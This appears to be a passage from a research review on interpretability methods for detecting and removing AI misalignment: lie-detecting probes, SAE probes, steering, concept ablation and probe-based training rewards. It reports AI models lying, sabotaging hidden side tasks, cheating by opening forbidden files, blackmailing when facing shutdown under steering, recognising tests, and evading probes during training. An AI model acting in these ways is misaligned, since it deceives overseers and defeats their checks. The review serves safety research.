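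Apollo's most quoted figure, the share of deceptive replies that its probe caught in a role-playing test, has also fallen, from 96% to 73.2%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the harmless replies instead of each reply's average score. That method does not guarantee that the probe will flag 1% of those replies. Correcting the threshold produced the lower figure. The AUROC is unchanged because it does not depend on a threshold.

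### Does the model know it is lying?

Cooney and colleagues also questioned whether earlier tests contained real lies. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might now believe the claim, or it might have learned a response that doesn't reflect any belief. They surveyed seven families of planted models, including AuditBench, and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs that contradicted their claims.

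They therefore trained 13 models that reasoned openly about a hidden belief in their chain of thought and denied it in their replies. For example, one resembled the user-gender models in the secret-keeping tests. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. The researchers also tested lies on instruction, using trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under neutral instructions. They compared four detectors:

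- Apollo's probe used the recipe above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe read activations at the point where the model answered yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples were lies and honest answers about which country a city is in.
- The unrelated-questions classifier used the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.
- A black-box judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the transcript and the chain of thought, without the instructions that told the model to lie.

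The table gives the median results for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
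| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe did little better than guessing on trained lies, although its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher than honest replies. This suggests that the threshold, which was set on ordinary chat, was wrong for these conversations. A developer using the probe would have the same problem, because they would have no labelled examples of the model's real lies to correct the threshold.

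The black-box judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies apparent from the chain of thought. But the judge also did better than Apollo's probe on instructed lies for all but four of the models they tested. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes a separate chain of thought before answering. On Llama, the judge scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84. A probe therefore seems most valuable when there is no written reasoning, or when the reasoning can't be trusted.

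### Probes on agents at work

The strongest results for probes so far come from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, which the research group FAR.AI published in October 2026. The researchers thought earlier probes had failed because those probes were trained on too few kinds of deception and read too little of the model, so they collected 163,016 training transcripts from 28 sources.

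The conversation in each of these transcripts shows whether a statement is false. Many transcripts begin with an honest or deceptive answer, after which the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers included both true and false replies after each kind of answer, so a probe could not succeed by treating every "yes" as a lie or by checking only whether the first answer was wrong. Their probes combined information from six layers, and the two most elaborate kinds also used many tokens instead of one.

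The researchers tested these probes on agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Every agent had an ordinary task, and some were also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with "No" as the agent's answer and once with "Yes", then subtracted one score from the other to remove whatever the conversation contributed equally to both. The probes were trained mostly on simple chats, so the agents' work was unlike most of their training data.

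For comparison, language models served as text monitors, reading the same actions but not the agent's reasoning or system prompt (the instructions that set up the agent). The table gives the AUROC for the best probe and the best text monitor.

| Environment | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences are small, but the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that raise far too many false alarms to be practical. When the researchers allowed each detector to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3. The probe also needed far less compute. The probes were still improving with more training data when the researchers reached the full dataset.

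By the standard of this report, this is a success on planted behaviour, but the comparison had several limits:

- The text monitors could not read the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to prepare for models whose reasoning is no longer informative. The result doesn't show that a probe beats a monitor that can read it.
- Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open models because their providers blocked many of the requests.
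- The researchers set each detector's 1% threshold on the test data, so the threshold might not hold elsewhere.
- They asked a more specific question in BashArena, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because vaguer ones caused false alarms. A developer might not know what to ask.

The agents also had explicit instructions to misbehave, which could affect their activations in ways that spontaneous misalignment would not. The researchers partly controlled for this by labeling the steps before the sabotage as innocent, so a probe that merely detected the instructions would have produced false positives on those steps.

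Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested lies that no one could identify from the reply alone. They asked eight models with planted goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whether they had a particular goal. The same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The probes did well on five of the models, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.997, and scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on the other three.

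But a much simpler method did equally well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This method, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations, had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most elaborate probe. The researchers had also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged, so reading the reasoning would have been enough to catch them.

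Another test used falsehoods that the researchers had not planted. Some models developed in China repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions but sometimes answer the same questions truthfully. The probes distinguished the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The models' developers may have wanted the false answers, so these may not count as misalignment. Claude Haiku 4.5 also supplied the correct labels by reading the answers, which shows that a black-box monitor without the same bias could recognise the false ones, so a probe would be useful mainly to someone who had no such monitor.

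### Deception, role-play or the topic?

None of these scores shows that a probe detects deception itself. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes built with Apollo's recipe often flag fiction and role-play. They also cite a 2024 analysis in which Levy concluded that a related classifier mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The training examples may encourage this because, although both instructions tell the model to pretend, only the deceptive one asks it to play a character very unlike its usual self.

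Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token to find out what determines a probe's performance. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

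| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

In one dataset, models came under pressure to contradict facts they knew. The original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, because it usually rated the honest replies as more deceptive than the dishonest ones. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The averages in the last row are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. But in their experiments on synthetic data, a specialised probe often beat the original when they knew the type of deception in advance.

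Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations nearly always contain something that separates honest from deceptive replies within one dataset, but a probe that works for one kind of deception often fails on another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind they are most worried about and build a probe for it. This is sensible for known risks, but it means giving up on a general detector that could also catch deception nobody has anticipated.

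How much this matters depends on how developers use the probe. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it would support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not have a particular goal. They consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods.

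Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steered paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of its honest ones. When a free user asked, the model gave the same false denial, but the probe flagged only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. The model may therefore not be lying to free users, but an auditor who tested it as a free user would wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal.

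All these models were also easier targets than a model might be if its training had taught it to hide from probes.

### Would SAE features make a better probe?

Many researchers expected SAE features to make probes more reliable. If a few SAE features correspond to the concepts that matter, a probe limited to those features should learn fewer accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar data. Researchers could also read the descriptions of the probe's features and remove any irrelevant ones.

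Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in a March 2025 study. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from users, which is a problem of misuse rather than deception. The training set included harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also included requests that only looked harmful, such as a question about the number of words in a dangerous instruction. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, jailbreaks and disguises.

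The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. With more features, the SAE classifiers did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

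This is partly because SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the original SAE, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that SAEs may have features for accidental patterns as well as relevant ones. They could not determine which explanation was right.

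The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, though the researchers thought they might have found the flaw without them.

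In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues asked the same question across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or a headline had appeared on a front page. They focused on four difficult conditions: very little training data, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

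In the main test, they imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary classification methods, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and scores it on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options to see whether the researcher's test scores would improve. With plenty of data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. It didn't improve with scarce data or unequal classes either. When some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, validation scores were unreliable, so they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes did worse on average.

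An SAE feature that seemed to represent the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting it in English text. The score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's description was correct for the English examples but did not show that the feature worked in only one language.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. To look for an explanation, Kantamneni and colleagues varied how much text each probe could use. When the SAE probe and the ordinary probe both used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probe could use the whole text and the ordinary probe still used one token, the SAE probe won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also combine information from the whole text, so much of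 the SAE probe's apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

SAEs were also good at revealing wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but an ordinary probe found similar errors. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo likewise found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. These results led the DeepMind team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* does not rule out that future SAEs will do better. The more recent *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests they would have to improve a lot, since SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

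### Probes in deployed systems

Ordinary probes performed well in these comparisons, and Smith and colleagues expected developers to find many uses for them as monitors that use little compute. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team at Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a jailbreak defense that combines activations from several layers and scores text as the model processes it.

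Probes in deployment mostly target misuse, in which a person tries to get harmful help, rather than misalignment. Misuse is easier to detect because the evidence is usually in the conversation. Developers can collect or write thousands of harmful requests, label them by reading them, and check the probe's mistakes the same way. They have no comparable set of confirmed cases in which a model deceived people for reasons of its own.

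Hollinsworth and colleagues nevertheless recommend using probes on any potentially risky model, including models with strong hacking abilities. They argue that cost may be one reason developers have not monitored their agents adequately. They also acknowledge that false alarms could be a problem in practice. One reason is that real sabotage is rare. Another is that an agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, so a probe that flags 1% of innocent steps would raise an average of three false alarms in an honest run of 300.

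## Can interpretability remove misalignment as well as find it?

When a probe flags sabotage, the developer can block the action, but the model is as likely as before to try again. It would be better to stop the model from misbehaving at all, and researchers have tried three white-box methods. They have steered a finished model while it runs, changed a model's activations during training so that it doesn't learn the bad behaviour, and made a probe's score part of the training reward. These methods have to work better than simply changing the prompt or training the model on better data.

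### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this effect when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it misbehaved in unrelated conversations. It is a convenient test case because the broad misbehaviour is a side effect of the training, and researchers can measure it with a fixed set of questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Models became broadly misaligned when trained on the incorrect answers but not when trained on the correct ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a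 bank. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each, had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers. References to adopting a "bad boy" persona then sometimes appeared in the model's chain of thought.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers compared them before and after the training:

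1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's original training data.
2. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions, calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
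4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the greatest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

These features suggest why the effect occurs. A model's original training text teaches it to imitate many kinds of character. Training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training examples more likely, and those characters also have other bad habits. Steering supports this explanation, since adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in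 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and lowered them almost to their original levels in misaligned ones.

But the model could also be repaired without using the feature. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after about 120 examples. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after much longer retraining.

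The toxic persona feature was more useful as an early warning. It was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the same questions but had become more deceptive.

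This is a good result for SAEs, but it lacks a measured baseline. The researchers say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler white-box methods, but they do not report whether a linear probe or a larger set of questions would have given the same warning. They also acknowledge that the task was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could compare each model before and after a short, narrow training run. Such training leaves the conspicuous traces that Minder and colleagues described.

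Misalignment that arises in ordinary training may not involve a villainous persona. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the usual model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that its answer would be graded. Suppressing a toxic persona might do little to correct such a model.

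### Steering a finished model

Steering a model at run time is the easiest white-box remedy to apply, but steering strongly enough to remove a trait can damage ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 10% of answers to be incoherent in their steering experiments, which would be far too many in a commercial product.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, found a similar side effect in open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Subtracting a trait's vector after harmful fine-tuning reduced the trait but also made the model less capable in general.

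Choosing the direction can also be hard, because two features that seem to mean the same thing may have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that responded to the word "green". When the researchers suppressed one, the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the other didn't affect this answer, but it changed the model's answer when they asked for green's hex code, which web pages use to specify the colour. The two features fed into different parts of the later computation.

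The same problem arose with features related to desperation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that discovered it would be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair. The model normally refused to use this information. Amplifying one of the desperation features made it resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others had no effect. A developer who picked a feature by its label could easily have suppressed the wrong one. Another Claude model was better at predicting which feature would work when it examined the later features each one influenced, but its predictions were still poor.

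Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of bringing a chosen concept into the replies of small Gemma models. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. For detecting concepts, the simple difference between two average activations worked best, and SAEs again did poorly.

AxBench tested whether researchers could add ordinary concepts to a model's output, so it is only indirect evidence about removing misalignment. A model with a hidden aim might not follow a prompt to abandon it, but steering doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

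### Keeping a model from learning the trait

Researchers can also use a direction during training instead of steering the finished model. The persona-vector paper introduced a method called preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model's activations during training. Suppose the training examples would push the activations from 0 to 4 along the sycophancy direction. If researchers add 4 along that direction, the activations are already where the examples would push them, so there is little pressure on the weights to change. When training ends and researchers stop adding the vector, the activations return to about 0. According to the paper, this limited the unwanted traits and damaged general ability less than steering the finished model did.

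Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept instead. If **v** is a direction of length 1 for the concept and **z** is an activation, the method replaces **z** throughout fine-tuning with:

**z**′ = **z** − (**z** · **v**) **v**

For example, if **v** is (0.6, 0.8) and **z** is (5, 0), their dot product is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from **z** leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with **v** is 0. The model has to learn the task without using that direction, and the researchers stop removing it when training ends. In tests of emergent misalignment on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were learning. CAFT also required no change to the training data, which could help a developer who cannot tell which examples are harmful.

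Sycophancy is one example. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo 3, an open model, becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO). In this late stage of its ordinary training, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. The researchers, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, asked the model factual questions, told it that its answer was wrong, and measured sycophancy by how often it changed the answer.

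Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the researchers could not find it in the data. A language model acting as judge classified fewer than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than preferred ones. The likely cause is that most preferred answers came from a large model and most rejected ones from a very small model. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo seems to learn the general difference between the two.

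Fel and colleagues added a penalty for relying on sycophancy. They calculated how much a sycophancy direction contributed to the model's preference for one answer over another:

contribution = (**g** · **v**) × (**z** · **v**)

penalty = λ × contribution²

Here **g** is the gradient, which measures how the preference changes when each activation changes slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose **g** · **v** is 0.5 and **z** · **v** is 2. The contribution is 1 and the penalty is λ. If training reduces **g** · **v** to 0.1 and **z** · **v** stays at 2, the contribution falls to 0.2 and the penalty to 0.04λ. The activation still contains as much of the concept as before, so the model can still recognise sycophancy, but sycophancy has less effect on which answer it favours.

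With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model ended the stage about as sycophantic as it had started, and kept nearly all the improvement on six tests of general ability. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same direction gave moderate results. The researchers also tried three ordinary remedies:

- removing suspicious examples from the data;
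- changing the reward for individual examples;
- inoculation prompting, in which training prompts request the unwanted trait so that the model doesn't adopt it by default.

All three did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. The result is some of the best evidence that a white-box method can remove a fault, because the fault arose in ordinary training and the method beat several alternatives. But the test covers only one kind of sycophancy, and the alternatives did not include training the model on examples of it standing by a correct answer.

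### Making a probe part of the reward

Developers often cannot list in advance every way a model might cheat, but a probe may detect cheating during training. Goodfire used probes to provide rewards in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which reported that Gemma 3 12B became 58% less likely to make up facts and performed as well as before on standard benchmarks.

In their November 2026 paper, Fel and colleagues applied the idea to cheating by Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt stated only a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the prompt told the model not to open it. The model could also succeed honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The researchers built the penalty into training as follows:

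1. The model made 32 attempts at the same puzzle, and each successful attempt earned a reward.
2. A probe for cheating scored the activations throughout each attempt, and the researchers kept the highest score.
3. They subtracted the group's average from this score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. They multiplied the result by a strength of up to 0.4 and subtracted it from the reward, so that training favoured successful attempts with low probe scores.

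Suppose two attempts both succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the strength is 0.4. If the first attempt's probe score is 1.5 standard deviations above average, its reward falls to 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. If the second attempt's score is half a standard deviation below average, its reward rises to 1.2.

Without the penalty, the model at first opened the file in about 15% of attempts, but within ten rounds of training it opened the file every time and stopped solving puzzles honestly. With the penalty, it almost never opened the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random direction did not help. When the researchers discarded every attempt in which the model opened the file, training produced an honest model in only one of three runs.

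They then gave the same models chess puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the best move. The original model opened such files in 30% of attempts. After ordinary training on the number puzzles, the rate was 99%, and after training with the penalty, it was at most 0.4%. The penalised models had not trained on chess, so they seem to have learned something more general than avoiding one particular file.

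The experiment does not establish that a probe was necessary. Opening a forbidden file leaves an obvious record, but the researchers listed no baseline that subtracted reward whenever the model did so. The most honest chess player also came from a version in which a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, read the attempts and the probe used its activations. That version needed only the smaller model's text, so it worked as a black-box monitor of the model being trained.

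A second experiment included more alternatives. It tested ways to stop models from helping with harmful requests, which is a problem of misuse rather than misalignment. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1, and the prefilled column shows the scores when the researchers wrote a cooperative opening for the model's reply.

| Training method | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, prefilled | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
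|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.87 |
| DPO, with a judge choosing the better reply | 0.25 | 0.55 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Training on the replies a judge ranked highest | 0.27 | 0.74 | 94% | 0.87 |
| Adjusting activations to satisfy a probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.84 |

The reward from the frozen copy of the original model reduced harmfulness by far the most. But the model also refused one safe request in five, and after much longer training its answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. All the methods kept at least 97% of the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks. Some of the difference may come from the training procedure rather than the probe, so the comparison would be more informative if the judge's scores had served as rewards in the same procedure.

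Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems, according to Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel expects it to work better on larger models because they represent concepts more cleanly. Booth quotes Naomi Saphra, co-author of *Mechanistic?*, as saying that "this could be a breakthrough", depending partly on whether the improvement justifies the human effort of identifying the relevant patterns. Independent replication would be valuable because Saphra had commented on a draft of the paper and Goodfire sells access to interpretability tools.

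An independent study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), was much less encouraging. Most models trained with simple penalties based on probes or language-model judges still learned to cheat, and they performed worse than models that had learned the task honestly.

### Does training against a signal destroy it?

The usual objection to these methods is that they may make the probe unreliable. If a model's reward depends on a probe's score, training can lower the score by removing the bad behaviour, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. In the second case, the model would still misbehave and the developer could no longer use the probe to catch it. Booth reports that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

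Fel and colleagues found that the risk depended on how training used the probe. When the score affected only the reward, training changed which attempts the model tended to make, and the original probe's balanced accuracy on cheating fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. When training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing, even though the model had stopped cheating. The harmfulness experiment showed the same pattern.

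*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reaches a different conclusion about the first case. In its experiments, a penalty on the reward was enough for models to learn to evade the probe by changing their activations. The models first learned to cheat in ways the probe had never recognised, and their activations shifted later, when cheating was already common. A probe that misses some kinds of cheating from the start may therefore be especially risky to train against. Fel and colleagues' probe may have been unusually hard to evade because opening a forbidden file is a single, clear event.

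Defenders of these methods reply that researchers can often recover a lost signal by training a new probe. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, new probes detected cheating with 0.97 to 0.98 accuracy after the original had failed. This works well when researchers have labelled examples of the behaviour. It is less reassuring for hidden deception, because researchers would first have to find examples of it without the probe.

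Another reply is that training usually teaches a model the easiest way to get a high reward. In a discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one of the researchers behind CAFT argued that an intervention doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as evading it is harder for the model than doing well by behaving as intended. The number puzzles fit this argument because the model could earn the full reward honestly. The argument is much less reassuring for tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, where cheating may be the only way to succeed.

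The same researcher was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe during training. Fel and colleagues' simulation of a small network gives this worry some support. When they repeatedly located an unwanted concept and removed its direction, the network began to encode the concept in a more complicated form. Linear probes could no longer detect it, but a more flexible probe could, and the network still used it. Fel and colleagues do not claim to have found every form of evasion, and they say it is still an open question whether their mostly favourable results will hold in the most advanced models.

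Developers can reduce the risk by using one set of probes for training and keeping others only for checking the result. They can also use probes only to monitor training, pausing when a probe's score starts to rise and fixing the task or data that caused the problem. This second method is slower and still selects for models with low probe scores, but it puts much less optimization pressure on the probe's signal.

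### What ordinary training can achieve

White-box remedies also have to compete with training methods that improve quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that search for ways to fix misbehaviour in other models. The study covered ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, cheating on tasks and compliance with jailbreaks, in small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

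For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data for training. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

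share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of the gap to 1 that it closed is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when the shares are uneven. With shares of 0.75 and 0.12 on two benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.435 but the geometric mean is 0.3.

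The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the best human proposal. But the human baseline is weak, because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

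Most of the successful methods used ordinary training. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Jailbreaks were an exception. The proposals for them combined safety training with a white-box technique, editing the direction in the activations that controls refusal. The agents could have used steering or other white-box methods for any problem, and their literature surveys covered activation steering. The agents seldom did so, but this is only weak evidence against such methods, because they tended to follow the most common approach in the published research.

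These fixes also lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The automatic check for lost ability missed this because it used too few questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Fel and colleagues' sycophancy penalty may preserve ability better, since it kept most of the gains from training, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model.

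An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, so a developer can now try many training methods before turning to the model's internals. A new white-box method should have to beat the best of these on unseen tests, with the same limit on how much ability the model may lose. Beating ordinary training that nobody has tried to improve is much weaker evidence for the method.

The automated approach depends on being able to measure the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little help with rare or unknown failures that no benchmark covers. White-box methods could have an advantage there. For example, the toxic persona feature became more active before any misaligned answers appeared. However, most white-box remedies also start from labelled examples of the trait, so someone must already have thought of it.

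Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers rejected any training data that increased evaluation awareness, which could have inflated this score.

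## Has interpretability helped with released models?

Evaluation awareness became a practical problem for Anthropic in 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and sometimes remarked on them. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured.

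### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a white-box investigation of the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers first looked at what changed inside the model late in training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often as the model grew more aware of tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, such features were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

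The researchers then steered the model away from these representations. They took the steering directions either from the SAE features or from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a scenario as fiction and one that introduced it as real. The steered model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some tests it misbehaved more, at a rate of roughly 8%.

This suggests that the original 0% was partly due to the model recognising the tests. The scenarios were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary conversations.

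Google DeepMind's team pointed out that the steering could also have caused the misbehaviour. Three things make this less likely. The model stopped mentioning tests, so the steering affected what it was meant to affect. The contrasting prompts in Hua's example differ only in whether the scenario is real and don't refer to bad behaviour. According to Transformer, the steered model was also still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, which would be surprising if the steering had simply damaged it. However, nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had sincerely believed in the scenarios, so the 8% can't be checked against a correct figure.

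The steering still gave Anthropic information that its usual tests had not, shortly before the model's release. The SAE may have contributed little, because the vectors from contrasting prompts did not require one. The main black-box alternative is to make the scenarios more realistic, which takes more work and may fail if the model learns to recognise the new ones too.

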